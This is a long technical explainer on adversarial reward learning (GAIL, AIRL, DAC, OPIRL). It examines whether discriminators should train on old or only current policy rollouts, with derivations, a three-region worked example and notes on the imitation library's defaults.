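# Old versus current policy samples in adversarial reward learning, and whether on-policy rewards overfit to the latest rollouts

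## How a reward is learned from demonstrations, and where old samples can be reused

Adversarial reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn a numerical score for behaviour from recordings of an expert, while training a new agent to earn that score. The score comes from a classifier that learns to separate the expert's behaviour from the agent's, so the agent scores well when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Training produces a growing store of behaviour from earlier, worse versions of the agent, and researchers disagree about whether the classifier should train on that store or only on the agent's latest attempts. Reusing the store requires no new data collection and may keep the score sensible for behaviour the agent has since dropped. However, the old behaviour may misrepresent what the agent does now.

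In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s at each time step (for example, the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot) and takes an action a (a set of torques). The environment's dynamics give the probability of each next state s′. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every step, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

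People usually write rewards by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to find a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. This reward is not unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and less trivial rewards can also fit the same demonstrations equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning was also slow for a long time, because many algorithms solved a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

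Behavioural cloning skips the reward and fits a policy directly to the expert's actions by supervised learning. With few demonstrations it tends to fail, because small errors take the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, a method between behavioural cloning and learning a reward first. GAIL borrows from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that separates generated images from real ones. In GAIL the policy replaces the generator, and the classifier, or discriminator, supplies the reward.

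### One round of training

GAIL and its descendants repeat the same few steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the resulting trajectories, called rollouts.
2. Train the discriminator D on the expert's state-action pairs with the label "expert", and on pairs from the policy with the label "not expert". The policy's pairs are the negatives.
3. Turn D's output for each pair into a reward.
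4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The demonstrations stay fixed during training, while the policy, its rollouts and the discriminator change. In each round of GAIL, Ho and Ermon take only one gradient step on the discriminator and one step on the policy before collecting new rollouts. The discriminator never converges against any single policy, so the final reward is the result of many small updates made as the policy changed.

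In the formulas below, D(s,a) is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon's paper uses the opposite convention, in which D is high for the policy's samples. Most later code reverses this, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out.

### What the discriminator's output measures

The mathematics needs one more object, the occupancy measure. It records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

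ρπ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Each policy has exactly one occupancy measure and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy ρE must behave as the expert does. GAIL aims at this match through a game between policy and discriminator:

min over π, max over D: E_πE[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

The first expectation is over the expert's pairs and the second is over the policy's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on that entropy.

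Hold the policy fixed and ask for the best discriminator. With equal numbers of expert and policy samples, each pair (s,a) contributes ρE log D + ρπ log(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is ρE/D − ρπ/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

D*(s,a) = ρE(s,a) / (ρE(s,a) + ρπ(s,a))

From this, as Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show, one common choice of reward takes a very simple form:

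log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(ρE/ρπ)

If the expert visits a pair four times as often as the policy, D* is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, about 1.39. If they visit it equally often, D* is 0.5 and the reward is zero. If the policy visits it four times as often as the expert, the reward is about −1.39.

GAIL's reward is a different function of the same D, −log(1 − D), which gives 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22 for these three pairs. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), the log-ratio reward in practice penalises a policy for over-visiting a pair as strongly as it encourages correcting an under-visited one, while GAIL's reward mainly encourages visits to under-visited pairs. In theory, both rewards lead the policy to match the expert, but they minimise different measures of distance between ρπ and ρE (the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence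 for the log ratio, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for GAIL).

GAIL's reward is never negative, so an agent can collect reward just by not falling over. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* by training a simulated one-legged hopper with a frozen, untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every pair. The reward was therefore the same positive number at every step, yet the hopper reached about a third of the expert's score. Good performance by a policy is thus weak evidence that the reward behind it has captured the task.

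For old samples, the ρπ in the denominator matters more, because the reward measures the expert relative to the source of the negative samples. Once the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere and an ideal discriminator returns 0.5 for every pair. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, because it no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad once imitation succeeds.

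### AIRL, and rewards that survive a change of environment

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that someone could take away and use elsewhere. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the training loop and changes the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The algorithm computes this directly, so only f is learned. It follows that log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s). Over a whole trajectory, the policy's return is therefore the sum of f plus a bonus for randomness, which is ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

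The benefit of AIRL is that f still varies between actions at the end of training, when the discriminator's output D no longer does. Once the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, exp(f) must equal the expert's action probability, so f = log πE(a|s). Within the theory, this is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state.

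An advantage function still transfers poorly to a new environment because of reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because over a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. Fu and colleagues rely on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that, without knowledge of the dynamics, these are the only changes to a reward that are certain to preserve the optimal policy. An algorithm cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions using demonstrations alone, so it may return any of them.

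This does no harm in the training environment, but it can do great harm when the dynamics change, as in a three-state example from Fu and colleagues. From a start state S, action *a* leads to state A and action *b* leads to state B. Returning from A to S gives a reward of +1 and returning from B gives −1, so the best policy always takes *a*. A shaped version of this reward gives +1 for taking *a* in S, −1 for taking *b*, and nothing on the way back. The best policy is unchanged. But if the two actions are swapped, so that *a* leads to B, the shaped reward still gives +1 for *a*, and an agent trained on it cycles through B forever, receiving −1 of true reward each time.

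Fu and colleagues call a reward that avoids this disentangled, meaning that it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some given set. They prove that a reward disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state. They also prove a converse for dynamics that satisfy what they call the decomposability condition. If the true reward depends only on the state, and a learned state-only reward gives the right policy in training, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics. The two rewards can differ only by a shaping term, and neither can vary with the action, so all states reachable in one step from a given state must have the same Φ. The decomposability condition requires that chains of these shared predecessors link all the states. Φ is then constant everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant, which does not change the optimal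 policy.

AIRL builds this into f:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is kept as the reward, and h absorbs the shaping that would otherwise end up in g. If the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the decomposability condition holds, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function (the best return achievable from each state) plus a constant. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward this way, but a version in which g also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage instead.

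Restricting g to states can lower performance. On the Half-Cheetah running task, with no change in dynamics, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the state-action version scored 1839.8. The guarantee also covers only the form of the reward at an optimum that real training may never reach. A state-only g can still be fitted to a narrow set of negatives.

### Two separate places for old samples

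Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL needs as few as 200 expert transitions but as many as 25 million from the policy, which is too many to collect on most physical robots. Discarding every rollout after one round is wasteful, and an algorithm can reuse old rollouts at two points in the training loop.

One is step 4, the policy update. Four reinforcement learning algorithms come up repeatedly in this literature:

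- TRPO takes one step per batch of fresh rollouts and limits how far the new policy may move from the old one.
- PPO clips its updates instead, and makes several passes over each batch before throwing it away.
- TD3 stores transitions in a replay buffer, uses them to train a critic (a network that estimates the return from each state-action pair), and improves a deterministic policy against that critic.
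- SAC also learns a critic from a replay buffer, with a random policy and a bonus for entropy.

TRPO is on-policy, and TD3 and SAC are off-policy. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) calls PPO "nearly on-policy", because by its later passes over a batch, the policy already differs slightly from the one that collected it.

A critic can learn from old transitions because the environment's response to action a in state s doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. Only the reward goes out of date, because the discriminator has changed since the transition was collected. The discriminator-actor-critic method (DAC) of Kostrikov and colleagues therefore recomputes the reward with the newest discriminator every time it samples a transition from the buffer.

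The other place old samples can be reused is step 2, as the discriminator's negatives, but this defence does not apply there. A pair from an old rollout is still an accurate record of the dynamics, but it is not a sample from the current ρπ. Including it among the negatives changes the denominator of the log ratio, so in DAC the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far. Whether that is a flaw or an advantage depends on what one wants the reward for. Either way, a programmer can make this decision independently of the choice of TD3 over TRPO. Orsini and colleagues, whose configurable program covers most of this family, gave the policy update and the discriminator separate replay buffer sizes.

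Crossing the two decisions gives four combinations:

| | Policy update from current rollouts (TRPO, PPO) | Policy update from a replay buffer (TD3, SAC) |
|---|---|---|
| **Negatives from the current policy only** | GAIL | No standard named method |
| **Negatives include earlier policies** | Original AIRL | DAC |

GAIL trains both the reward and the policy on samples from the current policy, while DAC reuses old samples for both. A comparison between them therefore cannot show which of the two changes caused a difference in results.

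As Fu and colleagues ran it, AIRL trained its discriminator on negatives from the previous 20 iterations as well as the latest rollouts, but only an appendix on training details mentions the older samples. The pseudocode in the main text has the discriminator separate the expert's data from the latest rollouts, exactly as in GAIL. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes both GAIL and AIRL as drawing fresh samples in every iteration and discarding all the old ones, which is wrong for AIRL as it was run. Anyone who reimplements AIRL from the pseudocode gets GAIL's treatment of negatives, probably without noticing. "On-policy" in a paper usually describes the learner, which is TRPO in AIRL, so the reader has to look up the source of the negatives separately.

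GAIL-B, a variant in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), changes only the negatives, which it samples from a store of every rollout since the start of training. Its purpose was to test whether a buffer makes the reward less dependent on the latest policy, not to save interaction.

### The default in the *imitation* library

Many people encounter these algorithms through *imitation*, an open-source Python library. According to the library's paper, *imitation* (2022), its GAIL and AIRL implementations share one training class and differ only in the discriminator, so a default in the shared class applies to both.

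The `gen_replay_buffer_capacity` setting controls how many policy transitions are available to the discriminator as negatives. According to imitation's documentation page, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the capacity defaults to `gen_train_timesteps`, the number of environment steps in one round, so the discriminator samples only from the most recent batch. The library's AIRL therefore belongs in GAIL's cell of the table unless the user raises the capacity. Setting it to about twenty times `gen_train_timesteps` would approximate the original AIRL.

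With an off-policy learner, `gen_train_timesteps` defaults to the number of parallel environments, so eight environments would leave the discriminator a store of eight transitions while the critic trains on a long history. This combination is the empty cell of the table, and a user can set it up by accident. It mostly concerns GAIL, because the AIRL class raises an error when the learner's policy has no method for computing the log-probability of an action.

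A buffer capacity set by hand can still be too small to retain samples from old policies. The AIRL example in imitation's documentation sets it to 512 and runs PPO in eight environments. By default, PPO in Stable-Baselines3, which supplies the learner, collects 2,048 steps per environment before each update, or 16,384 transitions a round in this example. The buffer overwrites its oldest entries first, so it ends up holding only 512 transitions from the newest round.

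## Why a reward may fit only the latest policy

Fu and colleagues explain in the AIRL paper's appendix why they added old samples to the negatives. They write that inverse reinforcement learning methods commonly learn rewards that explain behaviour only locally, around the current policy, because the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. A reward taken from the end of training is then hard to optimise from scratch, because such rewards "overfit to samples from the current iteration". To reduce the problem somewhat, they mixed in the 20 iterations of older negatives for both AIRL and GAN-GCL, an earlier design that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

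The paper doesn't compare training with and without the older samples, so we can't tell how bad the problem was or how much the mixing helped. Its other results offer little evidence, since both the AIRL rewards that worked in a changed environment and the GAN-GCL rewards that failed there were trained with older samples. The passage probably reflects the practical experience of people who had trained many such rewards. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) later made a similar claim and included the missing comparison, though with GAIL-style training instead of AIRL.

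"Forget" and "overfit" usually refer to different faults in a classifier, and old samples address them in different ways. Earlier researchers kept old samples for still other reasons.

### Earlier uses of old samples

AIRL descends from a method that Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, used to teach a robot from demonstrations. It learns a cost c, which is the negative of a reward. The model assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, so that cheap trajectories are common and expensive ones rare. Z is the total of exp(−c(τ)) over every possible trajectory, which nobody can compute for a real robot. Finn and colleagues estimated it from M recorded rollouts:

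Z ≈ (1/M) · Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Here q(τ) is the probability density with which the robot's controller produces τ. Dividing by q(τ) is a form of importance weighting, which corrects for the controller producing some trajectories more often than others. Each iteration added new rollouts to a store, and the cost update drew on the whole store. Because the stored rollouts came from k successive controllers, Finn and colleagues set q to the average of the k controllers' densities. They report that without the weights, the estimate is inconsistent and the method fails to recover good costs.

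Reusing old samples thus let Finn and colleagues estimate Z with few robot runs, but keeping all of them did not make the learned cost reusable on hard tasks. In one experiment, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup at a new position. It succeeded 84.7% of the time when cost learning continued at the new position alongside policy learning, and 34% of the time when they reused the earlier cost to train a policy. On an easier task, placing a dish in a rack, both approaches succeeded every time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned costs "tend to explain the demonstrations only locally", and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. The AIRL appendix also uses the word "locally" and probably draws on this experience, since Levine is an author of both papers.

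The pouring result is hard to interpret as evidence about old samples. The cup had moved, so the cost may have failed because of the new position rather than the new policy. The stored samples also covered a narrow range of behaviour. The robot's first controller already roughly tracked the average demonstration, and a constraint kept each new controller close to the previous one. The store therefore held few of the erratic movements that an untrained agent starts with, and keeping every old sample doesn't help with behaviour that none of them contain.

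Ho and Ermon (2016) described GAIL's discriminator as a "local cost function". A policy step that lowers this cost moves the policy towards regions that the discriminator classes as expert-like. This is enough for GAIL, which keeps only the policy. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) then linked guided cost learning to adversarial training. Its importance weights use an equal mixture of the demonstrations' density and the current policy's density, with no term for earlier policies. AIRL inherits this form, and the only policy in its discriminator formula is the current one, π(a|s). Fu and colleagues did use samples from earlier policies as negatives, but they mention no weights to correct for them.

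The closer precedent for AIRL's mixing comes from image generation. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a "refiner" network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real, against a discriminator that separated refined pictures from photographs. They noticed that the discriminator focused on the latest refined images, and the refiner could bring back artefacts that the discriminator no longer detected. They therefore kept a buffer of past refined images. Each discriminator batch took half its refined images from the current refiner and half from the buffer, and after each iteration new images replaced a random few of the stored ones. They argued that refined images from every stage of training are fakes, so the discriminator should recognise them all.

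Shrivastava and colleagues ran an ablation in which they used the refined images to train a second network that estimates where an eye is looking. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the history and 12.2 degrees without it. This is good evidence that old samples can improve the generator during training. It doesn't directly test Fu and colleagues' claim, because nobody trained a new refiner on the finished discriminator.

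Giving old samples only to the discriminator is still current practice. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies that take in images and language, uses replay for the discriminator but trains the policy only on the current batch of rollouts, as the original AIRL did.

### What "overfit" can mean

In the ordinary sense, a classifier overfits when it memorises a small batch. With few samples and a flexible network, a discriminator can separate the expert from the policy by accidental details, such as the exact joint angles in a handful of recordings. Its output is then nearly 1 on the demonstrations and nearly 0 on the rollouts, with few intermediate values to show the policy which changes would help. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that when discrimination is perfect, a reward of log D approaches log 0 and produces arbitrary policy updates,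 while a reward of D is almost constant. Fu and colleagues attribute GAN-GCL's poor results to this kind of overfitting. A discriminator of whole trajectories gets only 50 positive examples from 50 demonstrations, whereas a discriminator of single steps gets one from every step.

More rollouts from the current policy would reduce memorisation, as would a smaller network or a penalty on sharp changes in the network's output. Old rollouts help here mainly by making the batch larger. Memorisation is easy to detect because the discriminator performs better on the rollouts it trained on than on fresh ones from the same policy.

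*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, by Luo, Cao and Yu, makes the fullest argument that forgetting earlier policies affects adversarial rewards. It treats the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_N that appear during training as a sequence of separate tasks, where task i is to tell πᵢ from the expert. Neural networks that learn tasks one after another often lose the earlier ones abruptly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Each version of the discriminator should therefore work best on the policy from its own iteration, which Luo and colleagues call its compatible policy, and fairly well on similar policies. The final discriminator's compatible policy is nearly as good as the expert, but a new agent starts with random behaviour. Because of this policy dependence, the final discriminator may no longer be able to tell random behaviour from the expert's, so the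 agent's first rewards may be wrong and lead it astray. Luo and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on Half-Cheetah. Instead of keeping old samples, they save a copy of the discriminator every few iterations and average the copies' rewards.

Research on image generators shows forgetting more directly. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained a small generator on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator's points bunched together, then moved on each time the discriminator learned to reject them. By iteration 3,500 the discriminator classified the generated points from iteration 3,000 as real, and the generator kept going round the circle indefinitely. At several stages the discriminator gave higher scores to points further from the current generated ones, whether or not there was real data there. A reward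 that scored behavior this way would be of little use to a new agent, which starts far from the latest policy.

Thanh-Tung and Tran give two causes of the discriminator's forgetting. Its updates use no samples from earlier generators, and what it learns about the current fakes overwrites what it knew about the old ones. A replay buffer removes the first cause, but other remedies need no stored samples. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, penalised changes to the network weights that had mattered for recognising earlier fakes. They objected that a buffer like Shrivastava and colleagues' fills half of each batch with old samples, leaving less room for current ones. But their own method had to let old knowledge fade, because it could otherwise lock the discriminator into its poor early state. This compromise is harder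 in reward learning, because a new agent behaves like the early policies, and it was the early discriminators that trained against those.

The remaining fault would persist even with unlimited data and a network that forgot nothing, because the optimal discriminator depends on ρπ, which changes whenever the policy does. The log-ratio reward is zero wherever the policy and expert visit a state-action pair equally often, however good or bad that pair is. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) calls such a reward non-stationary and says that after convergence it cannot train a new policy from scratch, so people discard it. The paper lists AIRL among the methods with this defect, although one of its tables credits AIRL with recovering a stationary reward. In theory, AIRL's learned function f does avoid the problem.

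Forgetting and the moving target would both make the discriminator less accurate on old rollouts, so poor accuracy alone can't distinguish them. A discriminator that forgets loses something that would still be correct, whereas the moving target changes what is correct.

### A worked example

Suppose an environment has three regions, A, B and C. An untrained agent spends most of its time in A, the expert spends most of its time in C, and B lies between them. The table gives each policy's share of visits to each region, followed by the reward log(ρE/ρ), where ρE is the expert's distribution and ρ is the distribution of the negatives.

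| | A (poor) | B (on the way) | C (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Early policy's visits | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Latest policy's visits | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Reward, early policy's samples only | −4.38 | −0.51 | 2.89 |
| Reward, latest policy's samples only | 0 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| Reward, half from each policy | −3.70 | −0.48 | 0.69 |

Early in training, the reward strongly favors leaving A. By the end, the latest policy visits A as rarely as the expert does, so the latest-only reward there is log(0.01/0.01) = 0. The policy still spends slightly too long in B, so the reward there is negative. This suits the latest policy, which should spend less time in B and more in C, but a new agent that starts in A receives more for staying there than for entering B. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), has the same defect, with values of 0.69, 0.50 and 0.72 for A, B and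 C.

The half-and-half mixture ranks the regions correctly. A makes up (0.80 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405 of its negatives, so the reward there is log(0.01/0.405) = −3.70, and each move towards C immediately increases the reward. If the latest policy matched the expert exactly, the latest-only reward would be zero everywhere, but the mixture would still give the same order, with rewards of −3.70, −0.29 and 0.64.

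The latest-only reward can still lead a far-sighted agent to C, because C gives a small reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, crossing B yields a higher return than staying in A if the crossing takes 12 steps or fewer. If it takes longer, the best policy under this reward is to stay in A forever. Even when the crossing is short enough, an agent that learns by trial and error receives the penalty in B before it has ever reached C. A reward can thus have the right optimal policy and still be, as Fu and colleagues put it, "difficult to optimize from scratch".

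The moving target is the only cause in this example. The calculation uses exact visiting frequencies, so the discriminator cannot memorise a small batch. It also computes the best discriminator from scratch for each set of negatives, so later training cannot cause forgetting by overwriting network weights. A network with a perfect memory would still end at zero in A if it reached the optimum against the latest policy.

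Real discriminators may not reach that optimum. Only 1% of the samples from each side fall in A, and GAIL takes one discriminator step per round, so training moves the score for A only weakly towards zero. The network could keep its old low score for A for some time, which would help a new agent. But updates for B and C change the same weights and can raise or lower the score for A. The finished reward could therefore be better or worse in A than in the table, depending on how the network generalises.

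### Other ways to keep the reward informative

AIRL's f has some protection from the moving target. If the discriminator sees both states and actions and reaches its optimum against the latest policy, its formula implies

f(s,a) = log πE(a|s) + log(ρE(s)/ρπ(s))

In region A the second term is zero, but the first still depends on the action. If the expert leaves A nine times out of ten, f is −0.11 for leaving and −2.30 for staying, so a new agent gets a higher reward for leaving. But the discriminator has to learn this difference from the 1% of expert data that falls in A, so it could easily memorise examples or forget what it learned. If AIRL's final rewards really were hard to reuse, memorisation and forgetting are the more likely explanation.

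Ni and colleagues avoid the moving target without using samples from earlier policies. They train the discriminator only on the expert's states and the current rollouts, then use its density ratio to update a separate reward function. The update depends on how the ratio varies between trajectories. When the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the update is zero, so the reward function keeps its last value. In GAIL, the reward is computed directly from the discriminator, so it would become constant at this point.

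Sapora and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which involves the policy update more than the negatives. Older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms trained a policy to completion on every candidate reward, which tested whether a policy could learn from that reward before it was changed. GAIL and AIRL take only a small policy step each time. Their training doesn't check whether the current reward could guide an agent from the beginning, and a reward can fail at this with or without a buffer. Sapora and colleagues therefore keep all past trajectories but also occasionally reset the policy to a random one, less often as training goes on. Each reset produces new samples of beginners' behaviour, which the discriminator must classify under the current reward.

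The three-region example also gives some idea of how much history a buffer needs. The reward in A falls below the reward in B once samples from the early policy make up about 0.7% of the negatives. In principle, a small share of very old samples is therefore enough, provided that the discriminator learns from them. AIRL's window may not contain any, because it reaches back only 20 iterations, or about 200,000 steps at the batch size of 10,000 steps that Fu and colleagues used for the locomotion tasks. If all the policies in that window already behave like the latest one, the reward in A stays close to zero. A buffer that stores the whole training run keeps the early samples, but its negatives describe the current policy less accurately. In the half-and-half mixture, for example, the reward of 0.69 in C is correct for a policy that visits C half as often as the expert, but the policy in training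 already spends 85% of its time there.

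## What theory says about reusing old samples

Because DAC takes its negatives from a replay buffer R, Kostrikov and colleagues train its discriminator on a different objective from GAIL's:

max over D: E_πE[log D(s,a)] + E_R[log(1 − D(s,a))]

If ρR is the distribution of pairs in the buffer, the optimal discriminator is now D* = ρE/(ρE + ρR), and the log-ratio reward becomes log(ρE/ρR). The current policy affects this reward only through its share of the buffer. Chang and colleagues call this a fundamental problem of DAC, because the current policy is not guaranteed to end up matching the expert.

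In the three-region example, suppose the current policy matches the expert exactly (1% of its time in A, 9% in B and 90% in C), but half the buffer still comes from the early policy. The rewards are then −3.70 in A, −0.29 in B and 0.64 in C. The current policy earns 0.51 per step on average, but a policy that never left C would earn 0.64. The reward therefore pushes the agent away from the expert's behaviour and towards spending all its time in C. This would not happen if the negatives came only from the current policy.

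The push weakens as the agent's newer samples enter the buffer, and it stops when the buffer as a whole matches the expert. The current policy has to compensate for the early policy's many visits to A, but even never visiting A is enough only if the early policy supplies at most 1.25% of the buffer. At exactly 1.25%, the current policy would settle at 8.9% in B and 91.1% in C, which is close to the expert.

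The small share of early samples that a new agent needs causes little of this bias. If early samples make up 1% of the buffer and the current policy matches the expert, the reward is −0.58 in A and within 0.01 of zero in B and C, so it would barely change the current policy. The bias is serious when old samples make up much of the buffer, as they do early in training or after a short run.

### Importance weights

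The standard correction multiplies each buffer sample by an importance weight:

max over D: E_πE[log D(s,a)] + E_R[(ρπ(s,a)/ρR(s,a)) · log(1 − D(s,a))]

In the half-and-half buffer, a sample from C would get a weight of 1.89 (0.90/0.475) and a sample from A a weight of 0.025 (0.01/0.405). The weighted buffer would then have the current policy's distribution, so the discriminator's optimum would be the same as GAIL's.

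Kostrikov and colleagues give this formula but leave the weights out of DAC. They explain that the densities are hard to estimate, that the weights might increase the variance of the discriminator's updates, and that DAC works well without them. The densities are hard to estimate because, although the agent can compute π(a|s), how often it visits s also depends on the unknown dynamics.

The variance would be a problem even with perfect weights. Suppose 100 policies have contributed equally to the buffer and their behaviour hardly overlaps. The 1% of samples from the current policy get weights near 100 and the rest get weights near zero, so the buffer is no more informative than the latest rollouts alone. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, point out that high variance calls for more interaction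 with the environment, which the buffer was meant to reduce.

Exact importance weights bring back the moving target, which is another drawback for anyone who wants to reuse the reward. The early visits to A would stay in the buffer but have almost no weight, so importance weighting removes the benefit of old samples along with their bias.

### The effect on AIRL's reward

AIRL has an additional problem, because its discriminator D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)) contains the current policy's action probability. With buffer negatives, exp(f)/π must equal ρE/ρR at the optimum, so

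f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(ρE(s,a)/ρR(s,a))

Let πR(a|s) be how often the buffer's samples from state s contain action a. Separating states from actions gives

f(s,a) = log πE(a|s) + log(π(a|s)/πR(a|s)) + log(ρE(s)/ρR(s))

The first term, log πE, is the one AIRL is supposed to recover. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an expert who chooses better actions exponentially more often, as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning does. It shows that log πE is then a shaped version of the true reward, and that shaping leaves the difference in return between any two policies unchanged, so log πE is as good as the true reward for comparing policies in the training environment. The other two terms are generally not shaping terms, so they can change which policy is best. Once the current policy matches the expert,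 they cancel only if the buffer matches the expert too.

The middle term exaggerates whatever the policy has learned since the buffer's samples were collected. Suppose that in some state both the expert and the current policy choose action *a* 90% of the time and action *b* 10% of the time, but the two actions are equally common in the buffer. f should differ by log 9, or 2.20, between the two actions, and the middle term adds another 2.20. In a one-step task, a new agent trained on this f with AIRL's entropy bonus would choose *a* 98.8% of the time.

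Replacing π(a|s) with πR(a|s) in the discriminator's formula would remove the middle term. Finn and colleagues did something similar in guided cost learning by averaging the densities of all the controllers that had generated their stored samples. The state term would remain, and it is the useful one for a new agent because it keeps the reward low in regions like A that the early policies visited much more often than the expert did.

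In the original AIRL, the middle term was probably small by the end of training. TRPO limits each policy step, so 20 successive policies differ little once learning slows. The term could be large with a buffer that covers the whole run.

### OPIRL's derivation

Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, wanted to train AIRL from a replay buffer while still bringing the current policy to the expert. They start from an identity for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p and is zero only if p and q are the same:

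KL(ρπ‖ρE) = E_π[log(ρR/ρE)] + KL(ρπ‖ρR)

It follows from multiplying and dividing by ρR inside the logarithm. The first term on the right is the negative of the average reward the policy earns from a discriminator trained on the buffer. The second is a penalty for behaving differently from the buffer. An agent that maximises only the log-ratio reward ignores this penalty, which explains the overshoot in the three-region example. For the policy that matches the expert, the two terms are −0.512 and 0.512, which sum to zero. For the policy that never leaves C, they are −0.639 and 0.744, which sum to 0.105, so the expert's behaviour is best again once the penalty is included.

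Computing the penalty still requires samples from the current policy. To avoid this, Hoshino and colleagues adapt a technique from OPOLO, an earlier imitation method. They replace the penalty with an upper bound, an f-divergence, which they write in terms of an auxiliary function x(s,a):

max over π, min over x: E_π[log(ρE/ρR) − x(s,a)] + E_R[f*(x(s,a))]

Here f is a convex function that defines the divergence (unrelated to AIRL's f) and f* is its convex conjugate. They then express x through a critic Q, with r = log(ρE/ρR):

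x(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′)] − Q(s,a)

Inside the first expectation r cancels, leaving Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)]. Along a trajectory, the value subtracted at each step cancels the value added at the next, so only the value at the start remains:

max over π, min over Q: (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_R[f*(r(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′)] − Q(s,a))]

The first part needs only starting states and the policy's actions in them, and the second needs only stored transitions. No importance weights appear.

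However, the best policy under an upper bound on the penalty may differ from the best policy under the penalty itself. Hoshino and colleagues prove their bound for f(x) = ½x², but use ½x^(3/2) in the experiments. Suppose the agent in the three-region example could choose its share of visits freely, with the same half-and-half buffer. With ½x², the best policy would spend 11.3% of its time in B and 88.7% in C, close to the expert's 9% and 90%. With ½x^(3/2), it would spend 99.5% of its time in C, so almost all of the overshoot would return. The 3/2 exponent doesn't even always give an upper bound. If the policy stays within a region that holds one sixteenth of the buffer, and visits it in the same proportions as the buffer, the KL divergence is log 16, or 2.77, while the supposed bound is 2.

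Another difficulty is that random dynamics can bias the estimated objective. Chang and colleagues note that ValueDICE, an earlier method based on a similar change of variables, has an unbiased estimate of its objective only when transitions are deterministic. In OPIRL too, the expected value of the next state is inside the nonlinear function f*, so using a single stored next state gives a biased estimate.

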